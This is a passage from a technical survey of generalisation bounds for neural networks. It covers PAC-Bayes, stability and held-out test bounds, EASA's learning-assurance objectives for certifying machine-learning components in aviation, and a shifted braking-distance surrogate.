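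The remaining images therefore served much the same purpose as a held-out test set. The randomised classifier had an error of 0.0127 on the training data. For a single classifier fixed in advance with that error on 30,000 held-out images, an ordinary held-out bound at the same confidence would be about 0.0146, slightly better than 0.0155. The advantage of the PAC-Bayes approach is that training can still use the images that enter the bound. In *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues compared the two approaches on four classification datasets of 3,751 to 11,183 examples, and on smaller subsets of them. When data were scarce, holding out test data made the classifiers worse, while the PAC-Bayes approach avoided this loss and gave competitive bounds.

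#### From randomised weights to one regressor

All these figures are error rates of randomised classifiers. A randomised regressor in an aircraft would give different outputs for the same input, which makes it awkward to test. If the engineer instead draws one set of weights from Q and keeps it, the bound on R(Q) gives only a weak guarantee for that network. Since the risk is never negative, at most one draw in ten can have a risk above ten times the average, so R(Q) ≤ 0.028 limits the risk to 0.28 for at least 90% of draws. Some PAC-Bayes theorems bound a single draw directly, but the drawn network still differs from the one that ordinary training produced. Experimenters often also test the network whose weights are the means of Q, but the PAC-Bayes bound does not cover that network. For the convolutional network with the learned prior, the mean-weight version had a test error of 0.0105.

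With squared error, averaging the networks' predictions partly solves the problem. If the outputs and correct values all lie between 0 and 1, the squared error needs no clipping, and a regressor that outputs the average prediction of all networks in Q has a risk of at most R(Q). For example, if half the networks predict 0.4 and half predict 0.6 when the correct value is 0.5, each network has a squared error of 0.01, but their average prediction has an error of 0. The averaged regressor is deterministic, and the bound on R(Q) applies to it. However, an exact average involves infinitely many networks. An aircraft could instead carry a hundred networks drawn once from Q, which would take a hundred times the computation, and the guarantee would then hold on average over the choice of the hundred. The argument can fail when the loss is clipped. If the correct value is 0 and half the networks predict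 0 and half predict 10, the average loss clipped at 1 is 0.5, but the average prediction of 5 has a clipped loss of 1.

#### Losses without a ceiling

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained classifiers with the cross-entropy loss, which penalises giving the correct category a low probability and has no upper limit. To bound it, they set a minimum probability and rescaled the loss to lie between 0 and 1. Clipping a regressor's squared error limits the loss in a similar way.

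An assumption about the size of the losses can replace the ceiling. Let V be a limit on the average squared loss, over operational inputs and over networks drawn from Q. For any non-negative loss and any number λ > 0 fixed in advance, the PAC-Bayes argument gives

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + [ KL(Q‖Q₀) + ln(1/δ) ] / λ + λV/(2n)

With the best choice of λ, the last two terms add up to √( 2V · [KL(Q‖Q₀) + ln(1/δ)] / n ). In the running example, where the divergence is 5,806 and n is one million, the sum is 0.11 if V = 1 and 1.1 if V = 100.

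For a regressor with squared error, V limits the average fourth power of the error, which rare large errors can dominate. The regressor in the previous section has a loss of one billion on one input in a billion, so the square of its loss averages one billion, yet a million examples would almost certainly include no such input. An engineer who uses this bound therefore has to justify V by other means, such as physical limits on the inputs and outputs.

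#### Compression

Another way to favour some networks in advance is to give those with shorter descriptions larger shares of δ. A network that takes b bits to describe can have the share 2^(−b) if the engineer fixes the code beforehand. Suppose that pruning sets 90% of the parameters in the running example to zero and stores the other 1,310 as 8-bit numbers. The values take 10,480 bits, and recording which parameters remain takes about 6,100 more. With δ = 0.001, the gap is then at most 0.08 with a million examples, and guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.01 takes about 58 million. The bound covers only the compressed network, which is deterministic, so the aircraft must carry that network and its training error must still be small. Zhou and colleagues (2019) combined compression with PAC-Bayes. According to Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, Zhou's group pruned trained networks to a chosen sparsity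 and gave guarantees for randomised versions of the pruned networks.

### Stability of the training method

Stability bounds depend on how much one training example can affect the trained model. A training method is uniformly stable with constant γ if replacing any one example in any training set changes the trained model's loss on any input by at most γ. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives a similar definition in which one example is removed instead of replaced, and notes that stability can work where uniform convergence does not.

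To see how stability limits the gap, let f̂ be the model trained on a sample, and let f̂′ be the model trained on the same sample with one example replaced by a new example z′. On average over all samples, the loss of f̂ on z′ equals the risk, because f̂ was not trained on z′. The average loss of f̂′ on z′ equals the average training loss, because z′ is one of its training examples. Stability means these two losses differ by at most γ, so the expected gap is at most γ.

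An engineer needs a limit on the gap of one trained model. For losses between 0 and 1, the classical limit was of order (γ + 1/n) · √(n · ln(1/δ)). *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Feldman and Vondrak, 2018) reduced this to order √((γ + 1/n) · ln(1/δ)). Later work reached γ + 1/√n, ignoring logarithms, according to *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Liu and Lu, 2020), which proves that no general bound of this kind can be better by more than logarithmic factors. With a million examples, γ = 0.001 and all constants and logarithms set to 1, the three formulas give 1, 0.03 and 0.002.

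The last figure is close to what Hoeffding's inequality gives for a model fixed in advance, and it covers the deterministic trained regressor. If we knew that γ was 0.001 for the training method, the bound would not depend on the number of weights. But γ has to hold for every possible training set. A method that adds a narrow spike at each training example, as in the network constructed earlier, has γ = 1, because replacing an example removes its spike. Formulas based on the step sizes give γ for training with gradient steps on smooth convex losses, but a neural network's loss is not convex in its weights.

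#### Verifying how far training can move

*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) computes a limit on stability with software instead of deriving one by hand. It uses Abstract Gradient Training, which repeats the training run with an interval for each weight in place of a number. After every step, each interval contains the value the weight would have had if up to k training examples had been different.

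Suppose a network trains on 500 examples at once with a step size of 0.05, and training clips each component of an example's gradient to between −0.1 and 0.1. Replacing one example changes the average gradient by at most 0.2/500 = 0.0004, so it changes each weight by at most 0.00002 in the first step. In later steps, the other examples' gradients may also change, because they are computed at different weights. The intervals for the weights must allow for this, so they widen faster with each step. At the end, the software passes a test example through the network with these intervals as weights and obtains a range that must contain the example's loss.

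This gives a limit ε(S) on how much one replacement can change the loss for the observed training set S. The expected gap, however, is an average over all training sets, and training might be less stable on another one. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker therefore consider every other training set S*, with less weight on those that differ more from S:

B(S) = maximum over S* of ε(S*) · exp(−β · number of examples in which S* and S differ)

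Changing one example in S changes the logarithm of B(S) by at most β. A standard inequality for functions with this property then gives their main theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of S,

expected gap ≤ B(S) · exp( β · √(n · ln(1/δ)/2) + nβ²/8 )

When β has its default value of 1/√n and δ = 0.05, the exponential factor is about 3.9 for any n. The theorem allows a non-convex loss with no known upper limit, but the software must find a finite range for the loss when every training example may differ. Clipping the gradients helps because, with the settings above, no weight can move by more than 0.005 per step, or a total of 1 over 200 steps, whatever the training data.

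Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker tested the method only on classification:

- an artificial dataset of two interlocking half-moons
- odd and even digits in MNIST, with 500 training images reduced to 50 numbers each
- animals and vehicles in ImageNet, with a small network on top of a fixed image model
- hateful and other posts on Twitter, with a small network on top of fixed language models

The reported bounds are orders of magnitude tighter than other sound ones, and competitive with numerical estimates that carry no guarantee. On the half-moons, one such estimate repeatedly fell below the true gap. For networks of this size, the computation took between two and four seconds with 500 training examples, 100 steps and 100 values of k. The bounds became looser with more layers, and the deepest network tested had five hidden layers, one fewer than the running example. The standard MNIST network had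 a single hidden layer of 16 units and fewer than 900 parameters.

One version of the method averages the loss ranges over a separate validation set. In the MNIST and ImageNet experiments, this set had 1,000 examples, twice as many as the training set. With 100 values of k and 95% confidence for this step, the correction for using only 1,000 examples adds about 0.019M to the limit on stability, where M is the certified range of the loss. This limit is then multiplied by 3.9, so the bound on the expected gap cannot fall below about 0.075M. For a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality with the same 1,000 examples would limit the trained model's own gap to 0.04, also with 95% confidence.

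The main theorem bounds only the expected gap, and the trained model's gap can be well above that, as it was for runway regressor A. The theorem's δ is only the probability that the expected gap exceeds the limit computed from the observed sample.

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker also sketch a bound for the trained model, which they describe as considerably looser:

R(f̂) − R̂(f̂) ≤ γ̂ · ( 1 + √(2n · ln(1/δ)) ) + M · √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

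Here γ̂ is the largest certified difference in loss, on any one example, between networks that training could produce from any two datasets. With 500 examples and δ = 0.05, the factor after γ̂ is about 56, so for a loss between 0 and 1 the bound is vacuous unless γ̂ is below 0.018. With a million examples and δ = 0.001, γ̂ would have to be below 0.0003. But the two datasets may have completely different correct outputs, and training is useful only if it produces different models from them, so any method that learns much from its data will have a γ̂ far above these limits. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker suggest that sharper stability theorems could improve the formula. That would remove most of the factor of 56, but γ̂ would still be too large.

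### When no bound can be tight in every case

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested more than 40 complexity measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks and found that some failed in surprising ways. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) proved that no bound for large networks with little data can be uniformly tight, meaning close to the true risk for every training method and every distribution.

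Suppose a family of classifiers can produce every yes-or-no labelling of 1,000 equally likely inputs, and training on 500 examples returns a classifier h that fits them all. At least 500 inputs are missing from the training set. The risk of h is 0 if it is also correct on all of these, but about 0.25 or more if their labels are unrelated to h. The training set and h are identical in both cases, so any bound calculated from them is identical too, and it must be off by at least about 0.125 in one of the cases.

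The theorem makes this precise for any family of VC dimension d and any training set of at most d/2 examples. A bound that is accurate in the simple cases where h is right must be inaccurate for about half of all combinations of training method and distribution, so the result does not depend on one contrived distribution. Gastpar and colleagues think the result applies to many norm-based, PAC-Bayes and compression bounds when the networks are large, but they acknowledge that others may disagree.

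Stability bounds use more information, because they depend on the training method as well as its output. Gastpar and colleagues prove a second theorem, about such bounds, that holds for any loss function. Suppose a method performs well on some distributions and fails on others, and samples from the two groups often look alike. Then no bound can be tight for that method on all of these distributions. Their example uses parity functions, which output 1 if an odd number of certain input bits are 1. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. A method that favours some parity functions will therefore have an error of either 0 or 0.5, and a small sample is often not enough to tell which. For the methods they study, no estimate has an 86% chance of being within 0.25 of the true error for every parity function. In a similar problem with 11 categories, no estimate has a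 60% chance of being within 0.45 of the true error in every case.

A bound can avoid these limits if it states the distributions for which it should be tight, or if it assumes something about the training method that stops it from learning the favoured functions so well. Gastpar and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a bound for large networks include one of these kinds of assumption. The theorems apply only to bounds calculated from the training data, so they do not limit bounds calculated from held-out data.

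A certifier may not need a uniformly tight bound. A bound that is loose for most networks would still be useful if it were small enough for the one in the aircraft, which the engineer can check by calculating it. The theorem about families of VC dimension d also applies only when there are few training examples relative to d. With 32-bit weights, the running example has a VC dimension of at most 419,232, so the theorem cannot apply to it with more than about 210,000 training examples, and does not rule out a tight bound with a million.

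## What safety certification asks of a bound

A bound that is loose for most networks can still help to certify a particular network if it is small enough for that network. How small it must be and which quantity it must limit depend on what the certifying authority wants to know. Civil aviation has been unusually explicit about this, with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) specifically asking developers for generalisation bounds in its Concept Paper Issue 02 of 2024.

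### Learning assurance

Aviation authorities normally gain confidence in software by checking how its developers built it. The developers write requirements, derive the code from them and test the code against each one. This method does not work for a neural network, because its weights come from training data, not from requirements. In a text that Aviation Today (2021) quoted, EASA therefore proposed to shift the checks to the data, the learning and the verification of what the model has learned. EASA called this approach learning assurance. It saw the main challenge as guaranteeing that a model trained on a sample would perform adequately on operational data it had never seen.

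*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the corresponding development process, which EASA worked out with the Swiss company Daedalean. Developers first prepare the data and choose the metrics and candidate architectures. They then train the networks, select one and evaluate it on test data. After converting the selected network for the aircraft's hardware, they verify it again and then check that they used the data correctly throughout.

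The Concept Paper turns this process into numbered objectives. It is early guidance for applicants, and EASA warns that it is not definitive. For many objectives EASA adds "anticipated means of compliance", which describe the evidence it expects to accept.

### Objective LM-04

EASA's Objective LM-04 reads in full: "The applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds." EASA explains it using the two-sided generalisation gap and a bound of the usual form, with a tolerance ε and a confidence parameter δ. LM-04 sets no maximum for ε or δ.

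The objective belongs to the preparatory stage, before training. By then the developers know the architecture and the number of examples, which is all the classical bounds require. Most of the sharper bounds in the previous section also require the trained weights, so developers could calculate them only after training.

After training, Objective LM-14 requires the applicant to verify the anticipated bound on test data. A loose bound passes this check too easily, and no measurement could contradict a vacuous one. Suppose the regressor in the running example has a training error of 0.01 and a test error of 0.30. The measured gap of 0.29 is within the limit of 0.38 that comes from counting 32-bit weights, although the regressor is probably useless.

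#### The formula in the guidance

As an example of a bound, EASA gives a formula based on the VC dimension d:

gap < √( [ d · log(2n/d) + log(1/δ) ] / n )

The guidance formula gives 0.85 for a pseudo-dimension of 910,500 (the limit for the running example), a million examples and δ = 0.001. Mohri's theorem gave 1.41 for the same values. The guidance formula looks better only because it leaves out part of the theorem, and it fails altogether for small samples.

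Suppose a family of classifiers has a VC dimension of 910,500 and the training set is half that size. The first logarithm in EASA's formula, log(2n/d), is then log 1 = 0, and the formula limits the gap to 0.004. But if the operational inputs are spread evenly over 910,500 points that the family shatters, the training set contains at most half of those points. Some classifier in the family is right on all the points in the training set and wrong on all the others, so its gap is at least 0.5. Mohri's version replaces log(2n/d) with ln(en/d), which is at least 1 when there are at least d examples. An applicant should therefore treat EASA's formula as an illustration of how the gap depends on d and n, and calculate the actual figure from a theorem, including its constants.

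#### Does EASA call the bounds too loose?

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that EASA acknowledges, in its means of compliance for LM-04, that theoretical bounds are typically too loose for large neural networks. EASA does write in the guidance that the bounds for neural networks and other large models are often too high, unless the developers have far more training data than one could reasonably expect.

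EASA's statement is a little more qualified than their summary. It is limited to the current state of knowledge, and EASA says applicants may be able to rely on sharper bounds in the foreseeable future. Until then, EASA points to bounds from the testing phase, which do not depend on the model's complexity but require a large test set besides the training data. An applicant can therefore address LM-04 without a classical bound.

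EASA also gives neural networks in general as its example of large models. Even the running example, for which the pseudo-dimension theorem requires 246 billion examples, can therefore count as large under LM-04.

### The revision of 2026

In June 2026 EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper for a ten-week consultation. It extends the guidance to more techniques, including reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, and to advanced automation that may operate without a human present.

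According to Christensen and colleagues, the proposal splits LM-04 in two. Objective S-LM-06 covers the a priori part, a bound that theory supplies in advance. Objective SU-LM-14 covers the a posteriori part, the verification of generalisation once the model exists. They also map the old LM-14 to SU-LM-14. In their judgement, the bounds of statistical learning theory remain too loose for large networks to meet the a priori objective, while evidence about the finished network can meet the a posteriori one. (Their own evidence comes from a Safety Net, which pairs the network with a table of corrections.)

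The split separates two kinds of claim that LM-04 had combined, but it may create a new difficulty for applicants. Under Issue 02, they can answer LM-04 with a bound computed from test data. If such a bound counts only towards SU-LM-14, they need something else for S-LM-06, and the classical theorems give no usable bound for most neural networks. How serious this difficulty is depends largely on what EASA will accept as compliance with the a priori objective.

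The consultation closed on 12 August 2026. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities on 7–11 September, EASA (2026) still called the document "Proposed Issue 03" and described it as a step towards further guidance and rulemaking. A separate proposal from November 2025, NPA 2025-07, sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the European Union's AI Act.

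### What the aviation studies concluded

EASA's conclusion about generalisation bounds comes from its first joint study with Daedalean, which ran from July 2019 to March 2020, according to Cima and colleagues. EASA announced it as a study of the challenges of using neural networks on board aircraft. EASA later reported that the study had found that bounds for large models are often too large unless the developers have an unreasonable amount of data.

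The second study, by Cima and colleagues, was mainly about what happens to a guarantee after training. Developers often train a network on one kind of computer and run it on another, and they may simplify it in between. A bound for the trained network does not automatically cover the simplified one. For the clipped squared loss, a change in the output changes the loss by at most twice as much, so if no output moves by more than 0.001, the risk rises by at most 0.002. The developers have to establish that limit for all inputs, which a comparison on a few test cases would not do.

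EASA then commissioned a project to test methods for its open objectives. In the MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the company Numalis report on two years of work with three applications:

- transcription of air traffic controllers' instructions
- detection of aircraft damage in images
- collision avoidance with ACAS Xu

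The MLEAP Consortium first tried several bounds on very small models with small data sets, then applied them to the aviation cases. The bounds behaved differently across architectures, which made it difficult to draw general conclusions. For moderately sized networks, the consortium found that some bounds can be precise and that they add confidence that the behaviour seen on test data will persist. The results for deep networks were inconclusive.

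This finding is more favourable than the results calculated for the running example. A limit of 0.38 or 1.41 with a million examples is hardly precise, and even the network with 71 parameters had a limit of 0.14. The favourable cases probably came from sharper bounds than these, or from a looser standard of precision. Either way, they don't show that the classical bounds work for networks of moderate size.

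#### Using a bound to plan

A bound too large to certify a network might still help developers design one. EASA notes that more data typically narrow the gap and a more complex model widens it, and mentions compression as a way to obtain stronger bounds. It also lets applicants prefer a simpler model that meets the performance requirements, partly because such a model may generalise better. The MLEAP Consortium likewise recommends regularisation, which confines learning to part of the model family.

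This is reasonable as a guide to direction, but the numbers can mislead developers who use them to choose a network. Suppose they compare the 71-parameter network with the larger one from the running example on a million examples, and the training errors are 0.05 and 0.01. Adding the pseudo-dimension bounds gives 0.19 for the small network and 1.42 for the larger one, so the small network appears much better. If the real gaps are 0.001 and 0.005, the risks are 0.051 and 0.015, and the larger network's risk is less than a third of the small one's. The bound overstates the effect of complexity so much that the training error hardly affects the choice.

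Developers can rely on the square-root rate to see how quickly the need for data grows, but they don't necessarily need the 246 billion examples in the theorem, a figure too large to plan a project around. Some measures based on the size of the weights even correlate negatively with generalisation, which is why the MLEAP Consortium lists the misunderstanding of bounds among the common pitfalls of development. Developers who chose the network with the smallest value of such a measure could end up with one of the worst.

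### An average of 0.01 and the errors behind it

The bounds so far have been too loose, which a better theorem could fix. Even a perfect theorem would leave part of the certification problem unsolved. Suppose we could prove that the risk in the running example is exactly 0.01. The loss is still the squared error clipped at 1, in units where an error of 1 is unacceptable.

We have seen that such an average still allows the maximum loss on 1% of inputs. Markov's inequality extends this to other sizes of error. If a share q of the inputs has a loss of at least t, those inputs alone contribute at least q · t to the average. Since the average is R(f), q can't be larger than R(f)/t:

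Probability of [ loss ≥ t ] ≤ R(f) / t

| Size of error | Clipped squared loss | Largest possible share of inputs with at least this error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 4% |
| 1 | 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 1 | 1% |

The inequality turns an average into a limit on how often errors of a given size can occur, which is closer to the form of a requirement. But the limit is weak. It allows every input to have an error of 0.1, and it is the same 1% for errors of 10 as for errors of 1, because clipping gives both the same loss. If the unclipped squared error averaged 0.01, the limit for errors of 10 would be 0.01%, but a sample alone can't establish that average.

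No proof that uses only the average loss can improve on Markov's inequality. For every threshold in the table, a regressor reaches the limit if its loss equals the threshold on the permitted share of inputs and is zero elsewhere.

A better remedy is to change the loss. If the requirement is that errors above 1 must be rare, the engineer can assign a loss of 1 to each such error and 0 to all others. The risk is then the probability of an unacceptable error, so Markov's inequality is no longer necessary. A bound can be applied to any bounded loss, even one that training did not minimise.

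#### Errors in one direction

Squared error penalises overestimates and underestimates equally, but safety often depends on the direction of the error. Suppose two regressors estimate the remaining lifetime of an engine part, and one always predicts 0.1 too much while the other always predicts 0.1 too little. Both have a risk of 0.01, but relying on the first leaves worn parts in service, while relying on the second means replacing parts early. Under a loss that counts only overestimates, the first would still have a risk of 0.01 and the second would have a risk of 0.

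This mismatch, too, disappears once the engineer translates the requirement into a suitable loss, but that translation is difficult. The MLEAP Consortium observes that common metrics such as mean squared error measure only the component's technical performance, and that it is not straightforward to find an indicator that reflects what the whole system needs.

#### When every input counts

For some functions, no error rate above zero is acceptable. Christensen and colleagues studied simplified, open-source versions of the ACAS X collision-avoidance systems, in which neural networks replace a table of advisories. They require the network's advisory to match the table's at every grid point. One horizontal subsystem has 53,792 grid points, so an error rate of 1% would leave about 538 of them wrong.

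In principle, a bound could prove that there are no errors. If every grid point is equally likely, a single error means an error rate of 1/53,792, so any bound below that implies zero errors. For one network fixed in advance, showing this with 99.9% confidence (δ = 0.001) would take about 372,000 random grid points without an error. Inferring an average from a random sample is the wrong method when the inputs are few enough to enumerate, because checking all 53,792 points takes about a seventh as many evaluations and gives a certain result.

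### Regions of the operational design domain

The operational design domain is the stated range of conditions in which the system may be used. A risk of 0.01 is an average over this whole range, weighted by how often each condition occurs. If a region accounts for a share p of the inputs, the average loss within it can be as high as 0.01/p. That limit is 0.02 for a region with half the inputs and 0.2 for one with 5%. For a region with 1% of the inputs, such as approaches that are both steep and far off the centreline, the limit is 1, which is vacuous because the loss cannot exceed 1.

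Such regions matter to EASA, whose Objective LM-12 calls for verification that the trained model remains stable under disturbances such as sensor noise throughout the domain, including edge and corner cases. Under LM-16, the applicant must confirm that the performance evaluation covers all pairs of the domain's parameters. The evaluation should therefore reveal a model that fails only in haze at dusk, even if those conditions rarely occur together.

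An engineer could try to bound the risk in every such combination separately. With ten parameters, each divided into five ranges, there are 45 pairs of parameters and 25 combinations for each pair, or 1,125 in total. To limit the gap to 0.01 in all of them at once, with δ = 0.001, a network fixed in advance needs

ln(1,125 / 0.001) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 69,700

examples in each combination. If the rarest occurs once in 10,000 inputs, random collection has to continue until there are nearly 700 million examples. For a uniform bound on 32-bit weights, each combination needs 1.45 billion examples, and random collection about 14.5 trillion.

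A perfect theorem would remove the difference between these two totals, but the factor of 10,000 would remain. The engineer can reduce that factor by deliberately seeking out the rare conditions instead of waiting for them to occur. Rare conditions are then overrepresented in the data, so the plain average no longer estimates the risk in service, although the results within each region remain valid.

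Choosing the regions is also difficult. The MLEAP Consortium includes the meaning of 95% accuracy, and how the remaining 5% of errors are distributed, among the pitfalls it lists. If lightning strikes caused 5% of the damage in a set of inspection images, a detector could miss all of that damage and still find 95% of the total. The engineer would notice only after sorting the results by type of damage.

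### From errors per input to failures per hour

Aviation safety targets usually limit failures per unit of time. For large aeroplanes, the customary limit for a failure with catastrophic consequences is about one in a billion per flight hour. A generalisation bound limits the expected error per input, so converting it to an hourly rate depends on how many inputs the system receives in an hour and how its errors cluster.

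Christensen and colleagues give the update rate of the ACAS X systems as about once per second, or 3,600 times per hour. An error rate of 1% then means an average of 36 wrong outputs per hour. These errors could occur as 36 isolated errors in every hour, which a filter might remove, or they could all fall in one hour out of a hundred, making every output in that hour wrong. For an error rate p, the probability that an hour contains at least one error lies between p and 3,600p, provided 3,600p is below 1. If p = 0.00001, the range is 0.001% to 3.6%. The average alone cannot narrow this range, because it does not depend on the order of the inputs.

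If every wrong output were catastrophic, the network would need an error rate below one in 3.6 trillion. Demonstrating this with δ = 0.001 would take about 25 trillion independent examples, even if the network were fixed in advance and made no errors on them. That is 6.9 billion hours of faultless operation, or nearly 800,000 years. The sample must be this large because an event that happens once in a billion hours is very hard to rule out by observation. The calculation uses no uniform bound, so it has no looseness of the kind that a better theorem could remove.

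Designers avoid this burden by not relying on the network alone. Suppose that a dangerous encounter occurs once in 10,000 flight hours and that a separate safeguard misses one network failure in 1,000. If the network fails in one encounter in 100, the combined rate is

(1 / 10,000) × (1 / 100) × (1 / 1,000) = 1 in a billion per hour

The network now needs a failure rate of at most 1% per encounter, and 691 independent encounters without a failure would demonstrate that with δ = 0.001. The examples here are whole encounters instead of single inputs, and the calculation also assumes that the safeguard does not tend to fail in the same situations as the network. Both points belong in the safety assessment, and EASA requires applicants to report the measured test performance to that assessment.

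### When the data do not match operation

According to Cima and colleagues, guaranteeing performance on unseen data requires the inputs to match the right distribution. If they don't, even a perfect theorem gives a result that applies to the wrong distribution.

The damage can be much larger than the gap itself. Suppose that 5% of the inputs in service come from a condition that is missing from the data, while the others follow the training distribution. With a risk of 0.01 under the training distribution, the risk in service could be as high as

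0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.06

Reducing the bound from 0.01 to 0.001 would lower this figure only to about 0.05.

For simple parameters such as altitude or time of day, EASA suggests standard statistical tests that compare the data with the intended distribution. It adds that such parameters may describe images too shallowly, since nobody can list every possible background. Testing one parameter at a time can also miss serious gaps in the data. Suppose half of all approaches take place at night and half in rain, independently of each other. A data set split equally between dry nights and rainy days passes both tests, because half of it is at night and half is in rain. But it contains no rainy nights or dry days, which together make up half of all approaches.

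The check of parameter pairs in LM-16 would expose this omission but miss one that involves three parameters. If the third condition is a crosswind, a data set could contain only approaches with none or exactly two of the three conditions. Every combination of two parameters would then appear, but four of the eight combinations of all three would be missing.

For images and other complex data, EASA describes a discriminator, a function that takes a data set and estimates the probability that it comes from the right distribution. The developers check that this probability is high for suitable data and low for unsuitable data, but they can only test it on kinds of unsuitable data they have thought of. The MLEAP Consortium tested a range of methods for judging whether data are complete and representative. It found them useful, but their results were imprecise and needed expert analysis, and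 no single method was enough.

If the engineer knows how the frequencies of conditions differ between operation and the data, weighting the examples can correct the average loss. A condition that makes up 5% of operations but only 0.1% of the data needs a weight of 50. This raises the maximum loss from 1 to 50, so Hoeffding's inequality requires 2,500 times as many examples. For a network fixed in advance and a gap of 0.01, the number rises from 34,539 to about 86 million. Weighting cannot help with a condition that is absent from the data, because there are no losses to weight.

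The traffic, sensors and airports around a network may also change after certification, while the network itself stays the same because EASA does not currently accept systems that continue to learn in service. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect data drift and declining performance after deployment, which a bound calculated before the first flight cannot do.

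## Evidence that can be given for the trained model itself

Evidence gathered after training needs to cover only the network that training produced, whereas a uniform bound has to cover every network it might have produced. Random tests can bound how often the trained network fails, and verification software can sometimes bound its error at every input in a region. Both methods need something that a classical bound does not, such as fresh data or a reference function that supplies the correct outputs.

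### Exact limits from held-out tests

Suppose a requirement sets a tolerance for the regressor's error, and call any larger error a failure. Let p be the probability of failure on an operational input. The engineer freezes the weights, runs the regressor on n independent held-out examples and counts k failures. Each example then has probability p of failure, so k follows a binomial distribution, whatever the size of the model family.

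The exact upper limit on p, the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the solution of

∑ᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i examples out of n. The left-hand side is the probability of k or fewer failures, which falls as p rises. If the true p were above the limit, a result this good would have had a probability below δ. *Lecture Notes MAI1*, a course text on statistical learning, calls the bound sharp but inconvenient. In most cases a computer has to solve the equation numerically.

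If there are no failures, the equation reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ = δ, and the solution is p ≈ ln(1/δ)/n. For 95% confidence, ln 20 is about 3, so the limit is about 3/n. A limit of 0.001 requires about 3,000 tests without a failure, and a limit of one in a billion requires about 3 billion. Collecting 3 billion examples at one every three seconds would take about 285 years.

Bernstein's inequality gives a limit that we can write down directly. Let p̂ = k/n be the observed failure rate and L = ln(1/δ). If we take the earlier version for K models, set K = 1 and solve it for the risk, which is p here, we find that with probability at least 1 − δ,

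p ≤ [ √(L/(2n)) + √(p̂ + 5L/(6n)) ]²

The table compares the limits for 10,000 held-out examples and δ = 0.05, with Hoeffding's inequality in the last column.

| Failures | Exact limit | Bernstein limit | Hoeffding limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0003 | 0.0008 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 0.0017 | 0.0023 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 0.0118 | 0.0129 | 0.022 |

Bernstein's limit is close to the exact one unless failures are very rare. Hoeffding's is 40 times too large when there are none.

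### What repeated testing does to the guarantee

The calculation assumes that the network doesn't depend on the test set. This no longer holds if the developers find a failure, retrain and test again on the same 3,000 examples. A network with a failure probability just above 0.001 has about a 5% chance of passing without a failure. If the developers test 14 such networks, and these fail on unrelated examples, the chance that at least one passes is about 51%. If one does, the developers would wrongly claim a limit of 0.001 with 95% confidence.

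How much this weakens the guarantee depends on what the developers learn from each test. Suppose that an independent tester holds 10,000 examples and reports only "pass" or "fail", where a pass means no failures. The tenth network then depends on the test set only through the nine earlier fails. The union bound has to cover just ten networks, and the limit rises from 0.0003 to

(ln 10 + ln 20) / 10,000 ≈ 0.0005

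If the tester also reports the number of failures, each failed test has 10,000 possible results. The tenth network could then be any of 10,000⁹ = 10³⁶ networks, and the limit rises to about 0.0086. If the developers see the failed examples themselves and add them to the training set, even a lookup table could pass the next test. A pass would then give no useful limit, and the developers would need fresh test data.

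### Shifting a surrogate until it is safe

Developers may still use held-out data, called a calibration set, to adjust a single number if the theorem accounts for that choice. Engineers at Airbus and its research partners worked on this problem for a small network that estimates braking distance. It replaces a reference model that is too demanding to run on board. They call the network a surrogate, in a different sense from the surrogates of Negrea and colleagues. If the network overestimates the braking distance, the aircraft loses some performance, but an underestimate could send it off the end of the runway.

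*A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates* (Ducoffe, Gerchinovitz and Sen Gupta, 2020) counts every underestimate as a failure and bounds the probability of failure with Bernstein-type inequalities. An ordinary regressor does badly on this measure. *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation* (Ducoffe, 2022) reports that two networks trained on 544,000 examples underestimated the braking distance in 53% and 55% of tests, although their mean squared errors were only 5.7 and 5.3.

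The remedy is to add a constant to every prediction. This constant can be the largest underestimate on the calibration set, but the shifted network then depends on that set, so the bound for a fixed network does not apply. Ducoffe, Gerchinovitz and Sen Gupta instead use a uniform bound, which holds for all possible shifts at once. It stays small because the shifted networks differ in only one number, rather than in every weight. With 181,000 calibration examples and δ = 0.000000001, they limit the probability of an underestimate to 0.0004. On a separate test set, the estimated probability was at most 0.00001.

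For this choice of shift, a direct argument gives an even smaller limit. Suppose a shift of s would leave a probability ε of underestimation. The largest underestimate on the calibration set is below s only if all n underestimates are, which has probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is the same formula as for a fixed network with no failures, so choosing the shift this way does not loosen the limit. With the same n and δ, it gives ε ≈ 0.00011.

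The shift makes the predictions less accurate, raising the mean squared error to between 94 and 142. The error was lowest for a network trained with a loss that accounts for the later shift.

The meaning of the guarantee also depends on how the engineer draws the calibration inputs. Ducoffe warns that the choice of domain matters if the inputs come uniformly from it. If real landings occupy only 0.1% of the domain, underestimates on 0.04% of the domain could affect 40% of real landings.

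### Conformal prediction

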